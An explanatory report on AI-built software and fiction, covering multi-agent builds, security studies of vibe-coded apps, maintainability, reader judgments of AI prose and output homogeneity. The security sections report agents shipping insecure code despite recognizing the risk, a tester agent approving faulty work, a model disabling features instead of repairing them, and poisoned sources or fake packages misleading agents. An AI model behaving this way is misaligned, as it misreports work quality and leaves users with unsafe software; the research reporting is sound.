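Building and testing can also be assigned to separate agents. In Anthropic's experiments, the coding agent and the testing agent agreed in writing, before each round of work, on what would count as finished. The round for the game maker's level editor had 27 conditions. When a single agent received the same one-sentence request, it produced a program in which the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The team of agents cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play until reaching a wall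 that was too high to jump over.

At first, the tester would find a real fault, decide it was minor, and approve the work. It became much more useful after several rewrites of its instructions. In the $124 music program, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. But Claude can't hear, so the tester couldn't judge the music.

### Security flaws that a demonstration doesn't reveal

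The main objection to all these builds is that a working demonstration is weak evidence that software is secure, easy to change or accurate. Kapoor and colleagues describe two other long projects that illustrate the problem. In January 2026, hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents spent a week writing a web browser of over a million lines of code. It could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public. In February, Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, for about $20,000. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, but some users complained that it failed on "hello world", the traditional first exercise for beginners.

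Security is the best-studied of these concerns. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 publicly available web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. (Vibe coding means describing software to an agent and letting it write nearly everything.) AI auditors found 1,186 vulnerabilities that two of the researchers then confirmed. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and about two-thirds of all the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

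More than half of the flaws were violations of security rules that the prompt had not mentioned, such as the rule that the server must check whether a user may see a file. Others were unfinished work. One login page accepted any password because the agent had left a note to add the password check later and never added it. Someone testing the application with the correct password would not notice the flaw.

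The researchers then took 70 of these flaws, restored the code to its earlier state, and asked agents to build the same features again. They ran each setup 210 times:

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |
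| Short prompt plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Short prompt plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Short prompt plus security guidance in the harness | 11.9% |

The detailed prompt led to the least secure code. Judging from the logs, the agents seem to have followed its technical instructions literally and used less of their own judgment about security. Telling the agents that the code was for real use improved security far more than switching to the strongest model. In about a fifth of the runs in which a flaw returned, the agent had recognized the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with just a warning or a comment.

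These percentages don't apply to ordinary features, because the researchers chose cases where an agent had already failed once. They also didn't compare the applications with ones written by people. Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner to compare code written by agents and by people. When agents wrote virtually all the code in a session, it contained about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Some of that difference may be due to the kinds of work developers give to agents.

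The seriousness of a flaw also depends on the application. A map of public timetables holds little confidential information, while research software like Concord could hold participants' confidential answers. An agent can also be attacked during the build. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that poisoned sources and fake software packages can lead to direct harm when an agent acts on them. A long unattended build may involve thousands of web pages.

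Asking only for security can also cause problems. Willison (2026) quotes the developer of Spawn, an online game that agents update every hour. According to the developer, when GPT-6 Astra had to apply the fixes from a security review, it turned off the insecure features instead of repairing them.

### Building on an agent's earlier work

Software also has to be maintainable. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three changes to make to real Python projects. Each agent did the later tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The share of tasks agents completed was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

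The disadvantage seems to come from old bugs rather than messy code. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's earlier changes had left some tests failing, and the next task didn't ask it to fix them. The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed every earlier test.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. Agents did worse when working with agent code than with human code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, even though the study used only agent code that passed the existing tests. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code handled errors and unexpected input, which tests can easily miss. The study ran each task only once, and it used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now. Both studies used established projects with tests that people had written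 or checked. When an agent builds an application from scratch, it often writes the tests as well, and they may omit the same requirements it overlooked in the code.

Duplicated code is another problem, because a later repair has to reach every copy. Deng and colleagues traced 110 vulnerabilities to changes that agents had made in one place but not in others. In one application, an agent added an access check to new functions but not to 11 older ones. According to Anthropic's guidance, which Willison quotes, Claude Fable 5.2 merged duplicated code in under 10% of small coding tasks by default, but in about 75% when the prompt said that the model owned the code. Few people without programming experience would think to add that.

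### Wrong values in a program that works

As models improve, their programs crash less often, and the remaining faults are harder to notice. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models build 32 web applications and extend each one through a series of ten requests. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 did best. Every model whose results the researchers compared by type of test had the most trouble making new features work with old ones.

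Fable 5 failed 8.4% of the tests. Crashes and similar errors caused 2.2% of those failures, while wrong values or calculations caused 21.3%:

crashes: 0.084 × 0.022 ≈ 0.2% of all tests

wrong data: 0.084 × 0.213 ≈ 1.8% of all tests

Wrong data was therefore about ten times as common as a crash. The agents had at most 20 steps per request and never learned which tests they had failed, so a longer build with its own tester might do better. But Fable 5 also wrote the requests, which may have made them easier for it to understand.

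Nukrai and colleagues measured whether an application handled its data correctly, not whether facts from the web were true, which matters more for the travel-time map. A user could test the map's facts fairly easily by checking a random sample of flights. If a check of 100 flights found no errors, a standard rule of thumb would give 95% confidence that the true error rate was below about 3 in 100. That would still allow up to 66 wrong flights out of 2,200, but it would be much better evidence than browsing the map and finding that it looks right.

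### Choices the user never sees

Some of the numbers on the map depend on decisions as well as facts. Suppose a ship sails to a remote island every 14 days and the trip takes two days. The island is two days away for a passenger who arrives just before the ship leaves, but nine days away on average, because the average wait is a week. Either figure is defensible, and the choice changes the color of that part of the map. Mollick didn't see how Fable 5 made such decisions. He writes that the work happened "in hundreds of small choices I never get a vote on", and compares himself to a patron who commissions a work of art and judges only the result.

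Baumann and colleagues found that developers who followed an agent's work corrected, rejected or interrupted it, or reported a failure, in about half of all turns, and that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. In an unattended build, nobody makes those corrections along the way, so the user has to find the problems at the end.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding of the code. One participant said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another saw no point in learning to build what the AI could build anyway. That attitude is reasonable for a throwaway game but riskier for software that other researchers will rely on.

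Experienced users share these worries. In a survey of 21 of them for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones rather than constantly or not at all. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) proposes a tool that asks the programmer about design decisions, keeps them in an editable list, and links each one to the code it affects. If the agent building the map had asked Mollick at the start whether estimates were acceptable for remote places, he might not have needed the second round.

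## Fiction judged by readers and professional writers

GPT-5.5 wrote a 101-page role-playing game in April 2026. Mollick had asked the model to invent a fantasy world, write all the rules and tables that players would need, simulate people playing the game, and revise the rules in response. The result is an attractive PDF, published in One Useful Thing, with pictures from OpenAI's image generator. Mollick found the setting interesting and novel. The rules followed patterns from existing games, with some new elements.

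The prose was much weaker. Mollick complained of ornate sentences, complicated ideas that don't fully succeed, characters who all speak in the same clipped tone, and the name "Mara", which he says frequent readers of AI writing will recognize. One of the metaphors he quotes is "weather and architecture are the same argument at different speeds".

It's hard to say what this line means, though it sounds like an insight. An argument needs opposing sides or a conclusion, and the weather has neither. The "different speeds" make some sense, because a storm passes in hours and a building can last for centuries, but that only means weather changes faster than buildings do. "Music and geology are the same argument at different speeds" sounds just as deep, so the original can't have much to do with weather or architecture in particular. It also doesn't give players anything to use, such as a city that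 moves its walls after every storm.

In Sana's podcast episode *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, Mollick said that AI writing often relies on readers to supply meaning. A stretched metaphor may have no meaning of its own, but readers can find it meaningful by assigning one. They are less likely to keep doing so for 101 pages.

Mollick still found the style "weird" in June, when he tested Claude Fable 5, but he is one reader and wasn't judging blind. The same model followed an extremely strict rule about words when it wrote a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word starts with s.

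### Trained writers against models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested AI prose under controlled conditions in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the content required. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages.

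GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 passages from the same instructions. The researchers call this condition "prompting", but the prompt was much longer than a paragraph.

For a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of texts. They bought ebooks of the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. They left the test passages out of the training data.

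The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. In blind comparisons of a human passage and an AI passage, they picked the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the imitation that was closer to it in style. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage:

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
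|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The figures for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which can make a preference look larger than it is. If judges choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio compares the odds of an AI win with the odds of a human win:

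odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

When trained writers judged the quality of fine-tuned passages, they preferred the AI passage about 58% of the time, which corresponds to an odds ratio of (0.58 / 0.42)² ≈ 1.9. The AI passage won about 1.4 times for every loss, although "1.9 times the odds" may sound like almost two wins for every loss.

Majority votes can exaggerate a preference too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that the trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs in the prompting condition. Three writers judged each pair, and the majority decided. If each writer independently picks the human passage 73.5% of the time, the chance that at least two of the three do so is:

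0.735³ + 3 × 0.735² × 0.265 ≈ 0.83

The two papers therefore describe the same preference in different ways.

### What fine-tuning changed

The trained writers rejected the passages that GPT-4o and other models wrote from prompts alone. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned, they slightly preferred its passages to their colleagues' work. This implies that much of its weakness was in its default style, and that it could learn to write quite differently.

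Fine-tuning also made the passages harder to recognize as AI-written. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers tended to like prompted passages less when Pangram scored them as more AI-like. Clichés explained about 16% of that link, and three measured features of style together explained about 25%, leaving most of it unexplained.

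The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o could invent a good story, because the instructions already specified the characters and events. A 450-word passage also can't test plot or structure. The writers were imitating famous authors rather than writing in their own voices, and nobody compared the AI passages with those authors' originals. The fine-tuned results come from only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones.

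Even so, the low cost could affect publishing. Fine-tuning a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which a person would still have to turn into a coherent book.

### What experts notice and other readers don't

The general readers already preferred the prompted passages for quality, by 57% to 43%, while the trained writers strongly disliked them. Their written explanations suggest that the two groups disagreed because they looked for different things. General readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. The trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, and whether an image served the passage's meaning.

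A general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for long sentences, so a good imitation should have them.

The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 for the quality of the prompted passages and the general readers scored 0.08. The trained writers may have agreed partly because they studied in similar programs. The general readers had very different tastes, so their small average preference for AI prose doesn't mean that a typical reader reliably prefers it.

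Smooth prose can also mislead experts. When the researchers told 21 of the writers which of their preferred passages were by AI, one admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognizing AI writing.

### Tests with more recent stories

The models in that experiment date from 2024. In a later New York Times quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. According to SmarterX, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the AI passages, and the human authors included Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Hilary Mantel. The passages were only a few sentences long, and the writer Ben Mauk objected that a book develops its voice and ideas over thousands of words. The quiz shows that a recent model can write an appealing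 paragraph, but it didn't test whether the model can write an appealing story.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with 1,682 participants. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East adds that readers familiar with fiction were no better than others at identifying the human stories, but readers with experience of AI were better.

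The ratings of these six stories are fairly precise because the study had many participants, but six stories are too few to be representative. One unusually dull human story could account for much of the difference. The study therefore only weakly supports a headline like Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026).

Readers preferred human scripts in a smaller comparison of scripts for short video dramas. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared human scripts with those of an AI system that had built up a library of writing skills. They chose the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, with seven ties. The most common complaint about the AI scripts was the dialogue. But the professional screenwriter in the group preferred the AI version in nine of 15 pairs, while the other four readers preferred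 it in only 12 of 60. Two of those four had co-written the paper.

Stories by the newest models may differ considerably from the ones in these tests. *IdeaLens* (2026) tried a detector of AI prose on stories by models released after its June 2026 data cutoff. The detector identified 98.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's stories and 83.2% of GPT-6 Astra's, but only 41.2% of Claude Opus 5's and 17.2% of Claude Fable 5.1's, so Anthropic's models, at least, no longer write quite like their predecessors. The latest version of Pangram still flagged at least 99% of the stories by each of the four models, which shows that their writing differs from people's but not that it is bad.

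### A leaderboard with professional judges

Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* has ranked more recent models using professional writers, including screenwriters, poets and copyeditors. Surge AI had collected more than 5,000 of their blind comparisons when it described the method. The leading models on its leaderboard are:

| Model | Rating | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1118 | 1097–1139 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1075 | 1053–1097 |
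| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1069 | 1053–1085 |
| Kimi K3 | 1066 | 1044–1088 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1066 | 1048–1084 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 | 1040–1082 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1055 | 1032–1079 |

GPT-5.5, which wrote the role-playing game, is rated 1038. If the ratings follow the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5 to Gemini 3.6 Flash about 56% of the time and to GPT-5.5 about 61% of the time. The ranges for the second- to seventh-place models overlap so much that their order means little.

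This ranking is a limited test of fiction. It mixes stories with business documents and everyday tasks such as emails to landlords, so a model could gain points without writing better fiction. It has no human baseline, and it doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert human judgment is valuable.

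### Why automatic judges reward overwriting

Surge AI's main argument for using professional writers is that other ways of judging fiction reward the wrong things. In Surge's own analysis, the automatic grader of EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing leaderboard, agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

One prompt was for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A version of Kimi K2 wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences, including one in which time moves like "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". Surge AI says its expert judges all preferred a story by Gemini 3 Flash, and one judge called the Kimi story "excessive to the point of parody". The same judge pointed out that it doesn't stick to the subject, because it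 continues until the narrator has a law degree and an ex-wife. The automatic grader strongly preferred the Kimi story for originality, writing quality and avoiding clichés.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. An LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, but human readers gave it only 55.2% of their votes. One reader chose the reasoning model's stories 80% of the time, and another chose them 37% of the time.

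*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an LLM judge's ratings with people's ratings of the same human-written stories. The correlation was above 0.30 for only one of 11 qualities, how elaborate a story was, and it was 0.01 for surprise. Ratings that don't reflect how surprised readers are will likely be a poor guide to whether a plot works.

Surge AI argues that casual users voting in public comparisons often spend only a few seconds on each one, so they favor confident, polished prose and miss holes in the story. It has seen stories by leading models in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls off a chair.

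### What readers do when they know

People also judge a text by who they think wrote it. In the Villanova study, some labels were deliberately false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from that of the label. Readers rated the AI stories higher, and they also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, so AI stories labeled as human-written would be rated highest.

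PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the largest set of experiments, 16 with a total of 27,491 participants. Some participants read identical texts under different labels. Readers again gave consistently lower ratings to texts labeled as AI, whether the texts were poems or stories, and whether the characters were humans, animals or robots.

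*Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect of authorship labels on ratings. Stories labeled as human averaged 4.72, those labeled as AI 4.52, and those without a label 4.37. But the study had only about 250 participants, and the gap between the two labels was about a seventh of a standard deviation. A study of that size would usually miss such a small effect, so this result doesn't contradict the larger experiments.

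It's less clear that the penalty changes what people do. In an experiment with 654 participants, Martin Abel and colleagues found that an AI label lowered people's assessments of a short story but did not change how long they spent reading or how much they would pay to finish it. Reading time and willingness to pay were unchanged even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

AI judges seem to share human readers' bias about authorship. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes a test in which 556 people and a panel of language models decided which of two texts better captured a given style. Both groups were strongly influenced by who they believed had written each text.

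Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI. People who know that a story is AI-written, as Mollick did, may also judge it more harshly than blind readers would. But Chakrabarty's trained writers didn't know the source, so a label can't explain why they rejected the prompted passages.

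### Whether a long story stays consistent

In a long story, unlike a short passage, the facts must stay consistent, events must have consequences, and the pace must vary. Something that seems important in the second chapter should also matter later.

Consistency is the easiest of these to measure, because a contradiction is two statements that can't both be true. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An LLM judge, o4-mini, searched each story for statements about the timeline, characters, setting, facts and style, then compared them in pairs. It had to quote both statements in every contradiction. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

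The main measure adjusts for length:

error density = number of errors / (number of words / 10,000)

GPT-5 had the lowest density, at 0.113 detected errors per 10,000 words, or about one per 88,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, or about one per 19,000. These rates are lower than complaints about AI fiction might suggest, since 88,000 words is about the length of a novel. But GPT-5's stories averaged only 9,050 words, and the density may not stay the same in a text ten times as long. The judge may also have missed subtle contradictions.

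Errors were most common in facts and timelines and tended to appear around the middle of a story. Most models made more errors when the prompt gave only a minimal plot setup than when it supplied an outline, an opening, or both a beginning and an end. Short prompts therefore seem to make consistency harder, perhaps because the model has to generate more facts and avoid contradicting them later.

Some of the older models wrote far less than they were asked to. GPT-4o's stories, for example, averaged 1,241 words, although every prompt asked for at least 8,000. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

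Better harnesses can reduce the errors. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system that tracks the state of the story as the model writes. In tests with 20 prompts and minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words, it had a lower error density than direct generation with all three model families. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested stories of up to 100,000 words. Their agent's longer stories were not noticeably less consistent or worse written than its shorter ones, even though it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. These results suggest that forgotten facts are partly a record-keeping problem, like the lost instructions in long coding projects.

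### Plot, pacing and pay-off

A consistent story can still be boring, and a story in which little happens has less room for contradictions, so plot and pacing need a different kind of test from consistency.

The method in *From Personas to Plot* (2026) imitates an editor. Two language models mark faults in the whole story, in five random sections and in five random sentences. For each chapter, they check whether a character's goal leads to a conflict and an outcome, whether the opening and ending hold the reader's interest, and whether the chapter is necessary. These are sensible questions, but language models may be poor at recognizing what readers enjoy.

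For *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people read each story in full and gave it five scores out of 100. The guidelines call for lower scores when characters are interchangeable, episodes are disconnected, or emotional moments are unearned. This is much closer to what Mollick meant by ideas that don't pay off, which a reader can notice only by remembering the setup and reaching the end.

Such tests take a lot of time. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes:

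100,000 / 250 = 400 minutes, or about 6.7 hours

Ten readers would need 67 hours to read one novel, while ten people would need about 12 minutes to play the median session in *AAAWorld*. The long reading time probably explains why so much research on long fiction uses automatic judges or stops at the first chapter.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) applies seven tests from narrative theory to first chapters written from 360 prompts. It suggests that general-purpose assistants do poorly at some of what these tests measure because their training favors resolving things, while fiction often has to delay the answers. Mollick made a similar point on the Sana podcast, saying that AI has trouble with plot and is trained to be too nice, so nothing bad ever happens to the characters. A first chapter can show whether a model raises interesting questions, but not whether it answers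 them in a satisfying way.

### The model, the style, the prompt or the judge

Default style is the most likely reason AI seems weak at fiction in short passages. Fine-tuning changed how the trained writers judged GPT-4o without replacing the underlying model. Developers could in principle train a model to have better habits from the start, but making one model write well for everyone is harder than fine-tuning a copy to write like one author.

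The writing also depends on the prompt. Mollick doesn't report asking GPT-5.5 for plain prose or distinct voices, so the game shows how the model writes when nobody specifies a style. A much more explicit prompt in Surge AI's test asked for a story about a man who helps an elderly neighbor look for her lost cat and slowly realizes that she may not have one. It also asked for quiet observations and for things "left unsaid between the characters".

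Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a restrained story. The neighbor appears at the door with her cardigan buttoned wrong, and the man later notices that her house has no food bowls or cat door. He never mentions it. An expert judge praised the gradual friendship and the subtle humor. But near the end, the narrator says that some things "were not meant to be found", which explains a theme the reader already understands. *Fabula* (2026) lists moralistic endings and a lack of subtext among writers' complaints about earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 spelled out the theme here despite an instruction not to.

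The judge's reasons also deserve some skepticism. The judge criticized the losing story, by Gemini 3 Flash, for stock elements such as a timid ginger cat and a lonely old woman, but the winning story also has an orange cat and a lonely old woman. The judge may have picked the better story without fully explaining why it was better.

A better prompt can't make up for every difference between models. The one-line Rita Mae Brown request led to a parody from Kimi K2 and a successful story from Gemini 3 Flash. Leaderboard ratings range from 1118 for Fable 5 to 754 for Amazon's Nova 2 Pro. Both models receive the same prompts, and under the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's answer over Nova 2 Pro's about 89% of the time.

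Different judges also value different qualities. A general reader isn't wrong to enjoy a smooth, clear story, and a publisher of light fiction might care more about that reader's opinion than an MFA graduate's. A literary magazine might care more about whether the voice is original. A story can please both general readers and MFA graduates, since both groups preferred the passages written by fine-tuned models.

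It is too early to say how much of the weakness in long fiction remains. The complaints about plot and pay-off mostly concern GPT-5.5 and older models, and the best results on consistency come from harnesses that most users don't have. None of these studies included a blind comparison of a complete novel by Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra with one by a person. Mollick's verdict on the role-playing game is good evidence about GPT-5.5's default prose in April 2026, but not about the best long story that a current model could write.

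## Why answers to the same prompt resemble one another

Language models often use the name "Mara", which appears in GPT-5.5's role-playing game, and they also tend to repeat the same metaphors, jokes and trees. Homogeneity is the tendency of answers to the same open prompt to resemble one another. It occurs within one model, when a user repeats a prompt and gets nearly the same answer, and across models, when models from different companies give nearly the same answer.

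In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree". Each model answered up to eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word".

### How researchers measure resemblance

Measurements of this resemblance usually start with sampling several answers to the same prompt. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random, so the answers can differ. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher temperature therefore makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

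One-word answers are easy to count. For longer ones, researchers compare embeddings, lists of numbers like the ones Zampa used for economics abstracts. Each list works like a direction in space. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Researchers average the score over every pair of answers to the same prompt, which is 1,225 pairs for fifty answers.

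Embeddings represent the general topic of a text better than its details. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with a method that matches the texts sentence by sentence. Another approach is to label the main idea of each answer and count the distinct ones. This is closer to what users care about, but the count depends on who does the labeling.

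### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity in model answers, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. It had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each and analyzed 25 of the models in detail.

In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

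Two answers to the same prompt share a topic however original they are, so a similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

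Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the study's most famous example. Jiang's team had said that the models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When a language model labeled 2,150 of the original answers, it found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones.

The original study had no human answers for comparison. These are now hard to collect, because people may use a chatbot to write them. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot and discarded it after suspecting that models had written most of the submissions. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, instead used an existing collection of answers by volunteers. They compared these with answers from 23 open-weight models to 390 prompts in 13 languages:

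| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. The gap for a single model is twice as large, but a person who answered the same question 50 times would probably repeat things too. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's, but the single-model gap barely changed when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters.

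People also favor certain answers, but less strongly. Parikh compared the models with US students who had listed examples in 20 of the same categories around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 36% of the students' first responses and 69% of the models' answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but the models named it in only 3 of 828 answers.

### Whether newer models are more alike

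Newer models still repeat themselves. Schaeffer's team tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on metaphors about 12 topics. Most of the models were newer than those in Jiang's study. The average similarity between metaphors from the same model was 0.805.

It's less clear whether different companies' models are converging. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a standard creativity test, in which models list unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance (1 minus similarity) between companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

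Qiu and colleagues found a similar decline when they used embeddings to compare 15 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. But when they matched sentences instead, the distance between models rose by 9.6%. The models also diverged in vocabulary and in how they open and close an answer. Within a single model, answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. So the evidence that each model is becoming more repetitive is stronger than the evidence that all models are becoming the same.

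The census includes models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and its results vary by company. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have moved toward the most common answers over time, while some recent Claude models have moved away from them. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, while most models say cheddar, so its answer is unusual among models but still predictable to its users.

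### The typicality explanation, step by step

The leading explanation traces the resemblance to the people who rate answers for training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer familiar text because it is easier to process and feels more truthful. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the one more helpful that had a higher probability under a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

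Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores new answers. If the raters favor typical text, the score for an answer y has two parts:

reward(y) = q(y) + a · log p(y)

Here q(y) is the answer's true quality, p(y) is its probability under the original model, and a is the strength of the preference for typical text.

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength b for moving away from the original model. If π(y) is the new probability of an answer, training tries to maximize the average of this quantity over the new model's answers:

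reward(y) − b · log(π(y) / p(y))

At the optimum, the quantity is the same for every answer. If it weren't, shifting a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would raise the average. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the following, where ∝ means "proportional to":

π(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(reward(y)/b)

The last step is to substitute the two-part reward. The typicality term becomes p(y)^(a/b), which combines with the p(y) already there:

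π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) · e^(q(y)/b)

In the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive, the exponent is 2 when a equals b. Suppose a model can produce three equally good jokes, with original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each square by their total, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 46% to 65%.

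A rare joke can still become as likely as the favorite if it is better, but with an exponent of 2, its lead in quality must be twice as large as it would otherwise need to be. Many open prompts have many roughly equally good answers, so even a mild preference for the familiar can decide which one most people see.

The team estimated a at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These figures are good evidence that a is positive, but they don't give the exponent for a real product. The test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and the exponent also depends on b.

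### Rival explanations

Ratings can't be the only cause, because much of the variety disappears before developers use them. A base model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. Zhang's team followed Tülu, a 70-billion-parameter model, through these stages on a poetry task. Its diversity score, 100 times the average distance, was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before preference training, though part of this early drop may reflect the model learning to answer the prompt at all.

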